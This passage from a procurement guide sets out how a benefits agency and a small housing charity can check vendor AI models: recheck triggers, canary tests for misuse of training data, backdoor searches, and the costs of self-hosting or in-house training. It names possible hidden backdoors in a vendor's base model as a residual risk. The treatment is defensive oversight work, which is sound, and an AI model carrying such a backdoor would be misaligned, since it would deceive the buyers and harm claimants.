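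| Adapter | Repeats attested training and all model tests |
| Base model | Repeats everything, gets a new warranty and looks for its canaries in the new model |
| Host or subcontractor | Checks the contract terms, access rules and attestation set-up |
| Benefit rules, with no change to the model | Writes new test files with the right answers under the new rules |
| Unexplained hash mismatch or fall in accuracy | Stops sending claims; caseworkers sort by hand until someone finds the cause |

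A change in benefit rules makes the model wrong, but this is easy to miss because its hashes still match those of the version the auditor approved.

B releases a new base model every six months, and a full recheck takes the auditor 15 days. The agency takes every second release and has B support each version for 18 months. This halves the number of rechecks, but the agency goes without some improvements.

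After three years the agency moves to another vendor. It exports its labelled files, test results and adapter, though the adapter won't work without B's base model. It then destroys its encryption key and collects B's deletion certificate. A year later, under a term that outlasts the contract, B lets the auditor measure the probability that its latest base model assigns to each canary. In 207 of the 400 pairs, the model assigns a higher probability to the file that the agency sent. That is close to the 200 expected by chance and well below the threshold of 231. The agency can therefore be fairly confident that B didn't make heavy use of its files, though the test could have missed lighter use.

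Some risks remain throughout. B's base model may contain a backdoor that the auditor's search misses. The cloud company has physical access to the TEE, and a government could order B to stop the service. The agency can accept these risks because caseworkers decide every claim and can go back to sorting by hand.

### A cheaper version for a small buyer

Another invented example is a housing charity that gets 300 enquiries a day and spends a minute sorting each one. That takes five hours a day, or about 1,250 hours a year. The charity can't negotiate with a large vendor or pay an auditor, but it can choose between vendors and limit what it sends them.

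| The agency | The charity | What the charity gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiates its own contract | Picks a vendor whose standard terms ban training on its data and offer zero retention | Training records, and damages above the vendor's usual cap |
| Has a model fine-tuned | Writes instructions for a general model | Some accuracy |
| Holds the keys to a TEE | Removes names and numbers before sending anything | Secrecy for the rest of the text |
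| Commissions an audit | Reads the SOC 2 report and any published reviews | Evidence about its own set-up |
| Runs 5,000 test files and a backdoor search | Labels 600 test enquiries, then 150 new ones each month | Any real search for hidden behaviour |

Published reviews are worth looking for because someone else has paid for them. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, including 15 preparing a public summary that a charity can read in an evening.

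The charity's version takes about six days to set up and three hours a month after that. It provides almost no evidence about how the vendor trained the model or whether the model has hidden behaviour. A person at the charity should therefore read anything urgent first, such as an enquiry that mentions an eviction date, whatever category the model gives it.

### Self-hosting, training in-house or going without

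Self-hosting makes sense when the data must not leave the buyer, or when an interruption in service would do more harm than using a slightly worse model. Hosting a model for a narrow task costs less than hosting a leading model. B's model fits on one GPU, so the agency could rent two, one as a spare, for about $53,000 a year at $3 an hour each, plus staff. The agency would probably find it harder to persuade B to license its weights than to pay for the hosting.

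Training in-house is worth considering when the buyer's main worry is that there might be something hidden by the vendor or in its base model. The agency has 200,000 labelled files and only three categories, so it could train a simple classifier without an outside base model. If that classifier were 89% accurate instead of 93%, caseworkers would have 40 more misrouted claims a day. At ten minutes each, those would take nearly seven hours, or roughly one full-time caseworker. Some agencies would accept that extra work to remove the base model from their list of risks. They would still have to guard against tampering by their own staff, and the classifier would learn the old habits in the files just as B's model did. A classifier also can't do tasks such as drafting letters, and few buyers could train a good enough language model themselves.

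Sometimes the buyer shouldn't use a model at all. If the charity had only 30 enquiries a day, sorting them by hand would take about 125 hours a year. The checks would take 84 hours in the first year, so even a model that never made a mistake would save only about 41 hours that year. If the agency let the model stop payments without a caseworker's approval, a hidden bias could leave people without income before anyone noticed. The available tests can't rule out such a bias, and damages paid to the agency months later wouldn't help those people pay their rent, so the agency should leave that decision to its caseworkers.
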